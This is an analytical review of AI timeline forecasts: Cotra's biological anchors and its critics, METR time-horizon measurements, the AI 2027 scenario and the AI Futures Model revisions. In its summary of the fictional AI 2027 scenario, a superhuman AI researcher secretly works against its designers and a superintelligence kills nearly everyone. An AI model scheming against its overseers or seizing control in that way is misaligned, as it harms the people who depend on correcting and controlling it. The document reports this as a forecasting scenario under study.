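The genome and neural network anchors start from the brain's processing speed instead. They assume that the model does as much computation as a brain per "subjective second", the amount of data a person takes in during one second (three or four words, for a reader). The genome anchor gives the model as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the human genome has bytes. The neural network anchors give it as many as today's networks would have if they did that much computation per subjective second. A model with more parameters needs more training examples. The computation needed for training is roughly the computation per subjective second, times the number of examples, times the length of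 each example in subjective seconds.

That length, the "effective horizon", is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A single sentence may be enough if the task is to answer a question about it, but judging a change could take years if the task is to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty and let it range from one second to a billion seconds.

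She also chose the weights by judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because engineers' first attempts are usually less efficient than nature, and partly because such a low requirement implied that some existing systems already had a good chance of being transformative. Starting from the anchor that requires the least computation, the cumulative weight passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, whose median is 300 billion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

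### When a project could afford it

Cotra projected three trends to the end of the century:

- **Spending.** After a rapid rise until 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- **Hardware prices.** The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, and levels off after a millionfold improvement.
- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, with a limit that depends on the anchor.

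The first two trends determine how much computation a project can buy. Multiplying that amount by the gain from better algorithms gives *effective compute*. A forecaster can then hold the requirement fixed at its 2020 level and estimate when effective compute will reach it.

Data on past prices supported the hardware trend, though extending it for decades was a judgement. The evidence on algorithms was thinner. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, to reach the same accuracy, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative models because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody had yet trained a transformative model to improve on. She admitted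 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component.

The combined distribution gave an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Her most aggressive settings gave a median of 2040 and her most conservative gave 2090. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or another bottleneck might cause delays, and too low for late dates, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI.

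### What compounding does to the date

Cotra's doubling times after 2025 imply that spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, compute per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.32. Combined, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Later measurements of growth are much higher. Spending on the largest training runs has grown about 2.6 times a year, computation per dollar about 1.35 times and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times, for a combined growth of about 10.5 times a year. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reports 10.7 from data that also count longer training runs. He puts Cotra's expected growth at 3.6 rather than 2.5, probably because he includes the rapid rise in spending that she forecast up to 2025.

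If effective compute starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows at a constant rate, it reaches the median requirement of each anchor in these years:

| Anchor | 2.5 times a year | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2045 | 2034 |
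| Evolution | 2066 | 2052 | 2037 |

This leaves out Cotra's limits on each trend, but at the slowest rate it gives 2049 for the medium horizon, which is close to her median. For the same anchor, the measured rate brings the date forward by 18 years compared with growth of 2.5 times a year, and by about 10 years compared with 3.6 times. The choice of anchor also matters less at the measured rate, because the factor of 10¹³ between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes 33 years to cross at the slowest rate and 13 at the fastest.

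The last column becomes doubtful after about 2030. If spending kept growing at this rate, each leading company would soon need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train a single generation of models, and about as much again to run them.

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Alexander gives Cotra's assumption for algorithmic progress as 1.3 times a year, which leaves about 2.8 for the growth in physical computation, against a measured 3.6. Cotra's decision to slow the Hernandez and Brown trend explains only part of the algorithmic error, since even the original trend of 1.7 is far below 3. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, and that algorithms advance much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

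### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an essay written as a series of imaginary conversations. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and predicted strong AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. They did so in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

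Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. Biology gives one data point about how much computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were unlike any engineer's. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He expects AI to differ from a brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy, so he considers a forecast based on the brain's computation just as uninformative.

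He also expected researchers to find cheaper methods than the enormous training runs Cotra described. He thought 30 years was long enough for a busy field to change its approach several times. He noted that the report's median was 30 years away, which fit the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away.

The comparison with watts is weaker than it looks, because machine learning performance improves fairly predictably with training computation, while intelligence has no such relationship with power drawn. Several older methods also succeeded only once researchers had more computation, as Epoch AI points out. This evidence justifies measuring progress in computation, but it does not show that AI becomes transformative at the level of a brain's computation.

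Cotra's defenders replied that the calculation was useful even if nobody ever built AI that way. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method valuable. He argued that if scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work, the date when someone could afford to do so is a rough upper limit on when AI will arrive, because any better method would bring it sooner.

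Yudkowsky put a version of this reply into his own essay. The Open Philanthropy character asked how he could call the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. Yudkowsky conceded that "there's some justice to that" and answered that the biological estimate gave very little information about when AI would arrive, but his own separate model of AI suggested that the estimate was too late. He also doubted that the upper limit was sound, because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

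The calculation can still be useful as an upper bound, but that doesn't justify using 2052 as the median. An upper bound of 2052 is compatible with AI arriving in 2025, so someone who saw it as only an upper bound should have given early dates more than 8%.

Five years later, Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has come mostly from scaling, and that the change of approach Yudkowsky expected has not happened. The closest was the 2024 shift to models that use more computation to reason before they answer, but Alexander does not think it was large enough to count. But Yudkowsky had also argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would find a better approach before the 2050s, and the first now looks likely.

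One passage of his essay came close to identifying the actual mistake. He wrote that if algorithms improve only as fast as Cotra assumed, the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with just 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which he found absurd. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year, it would have grown about 59,000-fold in the ten years from 2006.

### The revisions

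In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her forecast, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reasons concerned what transformative AI would require. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough, because the rest would soon follow, and that short-horizon training might be enough to create AI that could do this. She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. At growth of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold error in the starting point shifts the forecast by about two and a half years. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons.

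Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, published a successor model in 2023. Cotra had extended the trends in spending, hardware and algorithms without accounting for AI's effect on them. In Davidson's model, AI that can do part of the research helps improve chips and algorithms faster, and AI that earns money attracts more investment. Both lead to better AI, which does more of the research. He measured progress by the share of economic tasks AI could do. His central estimate was that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase. According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

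In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against newer data. In the version of the model he used, full automation of the economy came around 2040 and effective compute grew about 2.5 times a year, while the data showed about 12. Alexander writes that putting in the measured growth brings the date to 2030. Crox's own account is more complicated, because he made two changes:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
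|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Measured growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

(His figure of 2030 is the mean over several scenarios.) To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he acknowledged that this figure was hard to ground in evidence. He then used Davidson's gap to work out how much more effective compute would automate everything, which lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This part of his revision rests largely on a guess and removes about eight years when made alone, compared with about five for the part that rests on measurement.

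In Crox's aggressive scenario, AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026. That has not happened, and less than a month of the year is left. In his conservative scenario, it would happen in the mid-2030s.

### Structure, requirement and growth

The structure of Cotra's model is the part that has held up best. In 2020 she assumed that AI would advance mainly through larger training runs, and that effective compute would be a good measure of progress. Both assumptions have been right so far, and later timeline models, including the AI Futures Model, still use effective compute as an input.

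A comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared the framework to a climate model, which people can keep using while they argue about what to put into it. For example, someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with one for data. But one forecaster recalls changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Since the framework can give 2030 or 2052 depending on who fills it in, either date is credible only if the inputs behind it have support of their own.

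The requirement remains mostly untested. At the measured growth rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ in about 2025 without producing transformative AI, which supports the low weight Cotra gave that anchor. The next median, for the short horizon, is about two years away. Alexander thinks a horizon of seconds can already be ruled out, based on work by the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take skilled humans. Alexander's reasoning is that AI can already do tasks that take seconds, and many that take hours, yet it is not AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of data needed to judge a change during *training*, and a model trained on short examples may learn to do long tasks. That possibility was one of her reasons for shortening her timeline in 2022.

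Alexander also notes that the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would by itself give almost the same date as all the anchors combined. He is unsure whether averaging many anchors worked as intended or was lucky.

The growth inputs were clearly wrong, and Cotra made the problem worse by using single values for the improvement of prices and algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in a review that the model should have used distributions. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already noticed that the complicated model depended on one or two numbers, and that Cotra's algorithmic figure came from a single study of image classifiers. If she had given a one-in-four chance to growth of 10.7 times a year, a rate at which requirements holding 45% of the weight are met by 2031, her probability for 2031 would have been about 19% (0.25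 × 45% + 0.75 × 10%) instead of 10%. The median would still have been late, but the forecast would have been much less confident.

Transformative AI in 2042 would not count against even the original forecast, which gave nearly even odds of arrival before 2050. Arrival before 2030 would count against it, since Cotra gave that 8%, but the effective compute used to train the system would show more than the date about which part was wrong. If it were near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, Cotra would have been right about how much compute was needed and wrong only about how quickly it would be reached. If it were 10²⁹, she would have overestimated the requirement by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and the brain would have been a poor guide. The model's structure would be wrong if the decisive advance came from a method that depended little on large training runs, or if effective compute went far beyond 10³⁷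 and AI still could not do most economic work.

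## The AI 2027 scenario and the timeline models behind it

Cotra's calculation produced a distribution over dates but did not describe the years before transformative AI. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo instead wrote an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026 in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay on LessWrong. At each step, he asked what was most likely to happen next.

The essay appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and much of it has held up well. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to become popular, single training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and people to get better results by having models work through problems in stages. He wrote that the age of the AI assistant would dawn in 2026. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but in 2022 Meta built a system that played about as well as strong humans. He also expected AI propaganda to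 damage public debate more than it seems to have. The essay gave no probabilities, so nobody can score it, and many of its successes follow from his correct belief that bigger language models would keep getting more useful.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. On 3 April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong tournament record.

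### What the scenario depicts

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026, its systems automate much of its coding. In early 2027, China steals the weights of its best model, and by March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of its best engineers faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher follows in September, and its designers find evidence that it is working against them. The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and a superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI it can control, which leaves a small group of executives and officials with enormous power.

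Kokotajlo's median for these events moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

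One reader argued that a story built by always choosing the most likely delay before the next event will usually be too fast, because delays have the same long tail as arrival dates. Suppose a story has ten consecutive steps, each of which most likely takes one month but takes two on average. A story built from the most likely delays lasts ten months. If the delays follow a typical skewed distribution (a gamma distribution with shape 2), the most likely total is 19 months. Lifland replied that by "mode" he had meant only the most likely year for advanced AI to arrive.

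Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* is more speculative than his first essay, which projected ordinary progress over five years. *AI 2027* does so for only about two years, after which AI begins to automate AI research in the scenario.

### METR's time horizons

The dates in *AI 2027* depended heavily on a measurement that METR had published a few weeks earlier. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI model attempt each task several times and fits a logistic curve:

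P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

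In March 2025, METR found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Reaching a horizon of one month of human work, about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, models would reach it in the summer of 2028. They would reach it in September 2027 at 131 days per doubling, and in February 2027 at 89 days.

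The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May 2026, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

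It is also unclear whether equal multiples of the time horizon represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) estimates from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and finds almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth from GPT-4's horizon of under 4 minutes to the one-hour horizons of early 2025 look less impressive, and the growth from one hour to five during 2025 look more impressive.

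The largest doubt is whether the tasks represent real work. They are self-contained and can be graded by a computer, and most real work is neither. In a list of limitations published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors notes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths in *AI 2027* with those OpenAI and Google report from their internal work, and found the scenario's figures 111 and 114 times too high at 80% success. A factor of 111 is 6.8 doublings, so if task lengths inside the companies also doubled every four months, they would be 27 months behind the scenario. Naam thinks the gap is growing.

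METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses them to assess public models. In one task, models design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the newest models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

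### Growth that reaches infinity

The timelines model that the team published with *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. One extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and estimated how long it would take to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work. In both, progress sped up as AI began to help with research.

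In some of the simulations that extended the trend, each doubling took the same time. In others, growth was "superexponential": each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, the next take 0.9*T*, 0.81*T* and so on, and all of them together take

*T* (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the first doubling time. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon is infinite after 45. Starting from one hour, the two assumptions give:

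| Horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 33 months | 24 months |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 49 months | 31 months |
| 100 years of work | 79 months | 38 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

A reasonable argument supports some such acceleration. An AI that could do any task a human can, however long, would have no task length at which its success rate fell to 50%, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. But the argument doesn't establish when this happens or how sharply. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the shape that the 10% assumption produces. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start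 of such a curve, or a single change from one exponential to a steeper one.

The choice of percentage greatly affects the forecast. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, rather than 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. At 15%, it would take 30 months. The AI Futures Project's later model has a similar parameter, and according to METR's list of limitations, changing that parameter alone can move the date of full coding automation between 2028 and 2050.

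### titotal's critique and the faulty graph

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model. He argued that the superexponential curve had little justification beyond the forecasters' intuition, and that it largely determined the result. With that curve, the measured horizon has little effect on the forecast. If METR had found a horizon of one second instead of one hour, a model with steady doublings would predict a one-year horizon 53 months later. The superexponential curve would predict it only 10 months later, because that curve reaches an infinite horizon at month 45 wherever it starts.

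He also ran the model backwards in time. In the model, AI was already speeding up research, which implies that progress was slower in the past, and the resulting curve did not match METR's historical data. More generally, many differently shaped curves fit a handful of data points about equally well but give very different forecasts for the next few years.

Finally, titotal noticed that a graph the authors had shared, showing the horizon rising towards 2027, had a steeper curve than their model produced.

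Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that the critique had found several mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal $500. But he did not think the objections justified moving their medians much, or ruled out superhuman coders by 2027 as a serious possibility. The model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he had already allowed for errors he did not know about.

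Most of titotal's criticism of the model's soundness was right, but a model can be poorly supported without its dates being too early. The horizon has grown quickly since then. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the 80% horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph.

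### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised each numerical prediction as a "pace", where 1 means the world is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. One way to calculate the pace is to divide the time the scenario took to reach some level by the time the world took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, until October, which gives a pace of about 0.33.

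In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The components varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run.
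- The speed-up that AI gave to software research was well behind, mainly because the authors had come to think that it was lower in early 2025 than they had assumed.

The 65% also depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was close to schedule. Averaging over all 15 gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They considered computing power less informative about capability, so they preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. For example, if seven predictions about computing power ran at 95% and four other categories had two predictions each at 50%, the average over predictions would be 71% and the average over categories would be 59%.

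Their reason is sensible, but it could also justify putting the pace far below 65%, by giving the most weight to the speed-up to research. A critic pointed out that this speed-up was only 17% of what AI 2027 predicted, and the rest of the scenario depends on it.

AI 2027 places the takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would come 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

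In July the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method. Part of the rise came from new data, but in August the group also dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, SWE-bench, had been among the slowest items. The two grades therefore aren't directly comparable, and it is unclear how much of the rise was real acceleration.

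Their verdict on the story was also mixed. They thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss because China had not merged its AI projects. The scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, while the top American companies were within about two months of each other. These comparisons cover only the part of *AI 2027* that extends ordinary progress. The events that made it famous, an intelligence explosion and an AI that turns on its makers, happen in 2027 and later, and accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are little evidence about whether they will occur.

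### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the team replaced its first model with the AI Futures Model. It uses METR's horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then simulates how automation speeds up further progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead each choose their own parameters and adjust the result by judgement. Their medians for the Automated Coder were:

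| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The forecasters' timelines had lengthened in the year before these dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the reasons for the April change. METR had revised its tasks, and data from new models continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. With ten doublings still to go, the cut from 5.5 to 4 removes 15 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months.

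By August the authors had concluded that time horizons were a poor foundation, since nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needed or how superexponential the growth would be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to use "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Their simplest version has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's medians were:

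- AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast.
- An Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast.
- The excess over 1 doubles every 5 months.

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up is 1.2 | May 2029 |
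| Current speed-up is 4 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | February 2030 |
| Required speed-up is 32 | September 2028 |

The result is much less sensitive than the horizon model's was, which is an improvement, but the inputs are hard to measure. A METR experiment had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them most were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement between the two. He based his doubling time on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. He lengthened this doubling time to allow for an unusually strong model and for the views of other researchers.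 The surveys also reported different statistics, a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool in the first and a geometric mean in the second.

The team also tried a third method, which extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a fairly weak reason, because he chose the parameters for all three and already knew roughly what he believed. The team says they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but that unconscious bias could have affected their choices. Lifland did look at the simple model's output before setting some of his parameters.

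The three men's distributions also differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. From August, they made explicit that these dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Three months later the forecasts changed again. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of this acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR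 was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3.

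The public can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR disclosed this and how far its conclusions relied on the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump, with growth otherwise unchanged, could explain the results from public models, and that only results from unreleased models rule this out.

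Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the study, argued that doubled progress is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which has not accelerated, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra speed. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they must now improve 3 times as fast, and if they account for two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
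2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must be effectively 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the speed-up to coding at 2. Coding is only part of research, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they can hardly both be right. If 10 were the correct input for the three-parameter model, the remaining excess would take just over one doubling, and the Automated Coder would be about five months away instead of 21. Alternatively, METR's estimate is too high, or labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

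### The shift to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 plus 80% of an excess of 0.9), which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

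They also disclosed that their own model had done badly. In August, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026. If METR is right, that forecast has a log score of at least 3.2, which is worse than Yudkowsky's and Christiano's scores on the Olympiad gold.

To get new dates, they kept the model but threw away every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later, because it implied slower growth than in most of those simulations. Simpler extrapolations from staff surveys, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, and recent progress gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

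Filtering the simulations this way treats METR's estimate as a fact. A forecaster who trusted the model would have combined it with the estimate. To raise the probability of a large speed-up from 4% to 50%, the evidence has to be 24 times as likely under a large speed-up as under a small one. If METR's report was only five times as likely, the probability would be about 17%. The public evidence alone does not seem to support a ratio of 24, given that reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9. With the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, the part due to AI is about 1.3, at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected for the year.

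So the authors must either have put great trust in METR's redacted evidence or have concluded that the model was wrong. They say they concluded the model was wrong, and they looked for the faulty parameter but reached no firm conclusion about which one it was. The model's next forecasts are doubtful because it has just failed for unknown reasons, and the February 2027 date comes from the few simulations in its extreme tail. The simpler extrapolations are better support for 2027, though they use some of the same data.

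### What the revisions show

Frequent revision is not a fault in itself, because forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives. They should not be able to predict the direction of those changes in advance. The authors' timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026, which is consistent with an unpredictable direction.

The size of the changes can also be tested. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and updates correctly until it resolves, the squared changes in that probability should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. This leaves perhaps 20% at most for the harder Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Starting from 20%, the expected total is 0.16. Moving to 50% in November added 0.09 in a single step, and "probably" implies that he went above 50%. One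 surprising report can justify a change that large, but making such changes every few months would be a sign of overreaction.

The model constrained the forecasts only loosely. In August, three authors using the same equations got medians more than two years apart. Each then adjusted the output by hand, and when an outside report contradicted the model, they followed the report. The authors have mostly used the model to calculate what their beliefs imply, and those beliefs have come from METR's measurements, Anthropic's surveys and their own impressions of new systems.

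Still, it gave a probability for something observable within three months, and the authors published the failure themselves. The November forecast can be tested almost as quickly. If AI is accelerating its own development in the way the authors now think, the speed-up should be well above 1.7 by mid-2027. If it is still about 1.7, the gains are not compounding, and the case for 2027 will lose most of its support.

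## Surveys and expert panels scored against 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead work together and share much of their evidence, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Surveys collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people, many of whom do not expect AI to transform the world soon. Several included questions about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics in 2025 and 2026, and most of the answers can now be compared with what happened.

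### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered $50 for taking part. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only two of these venues.

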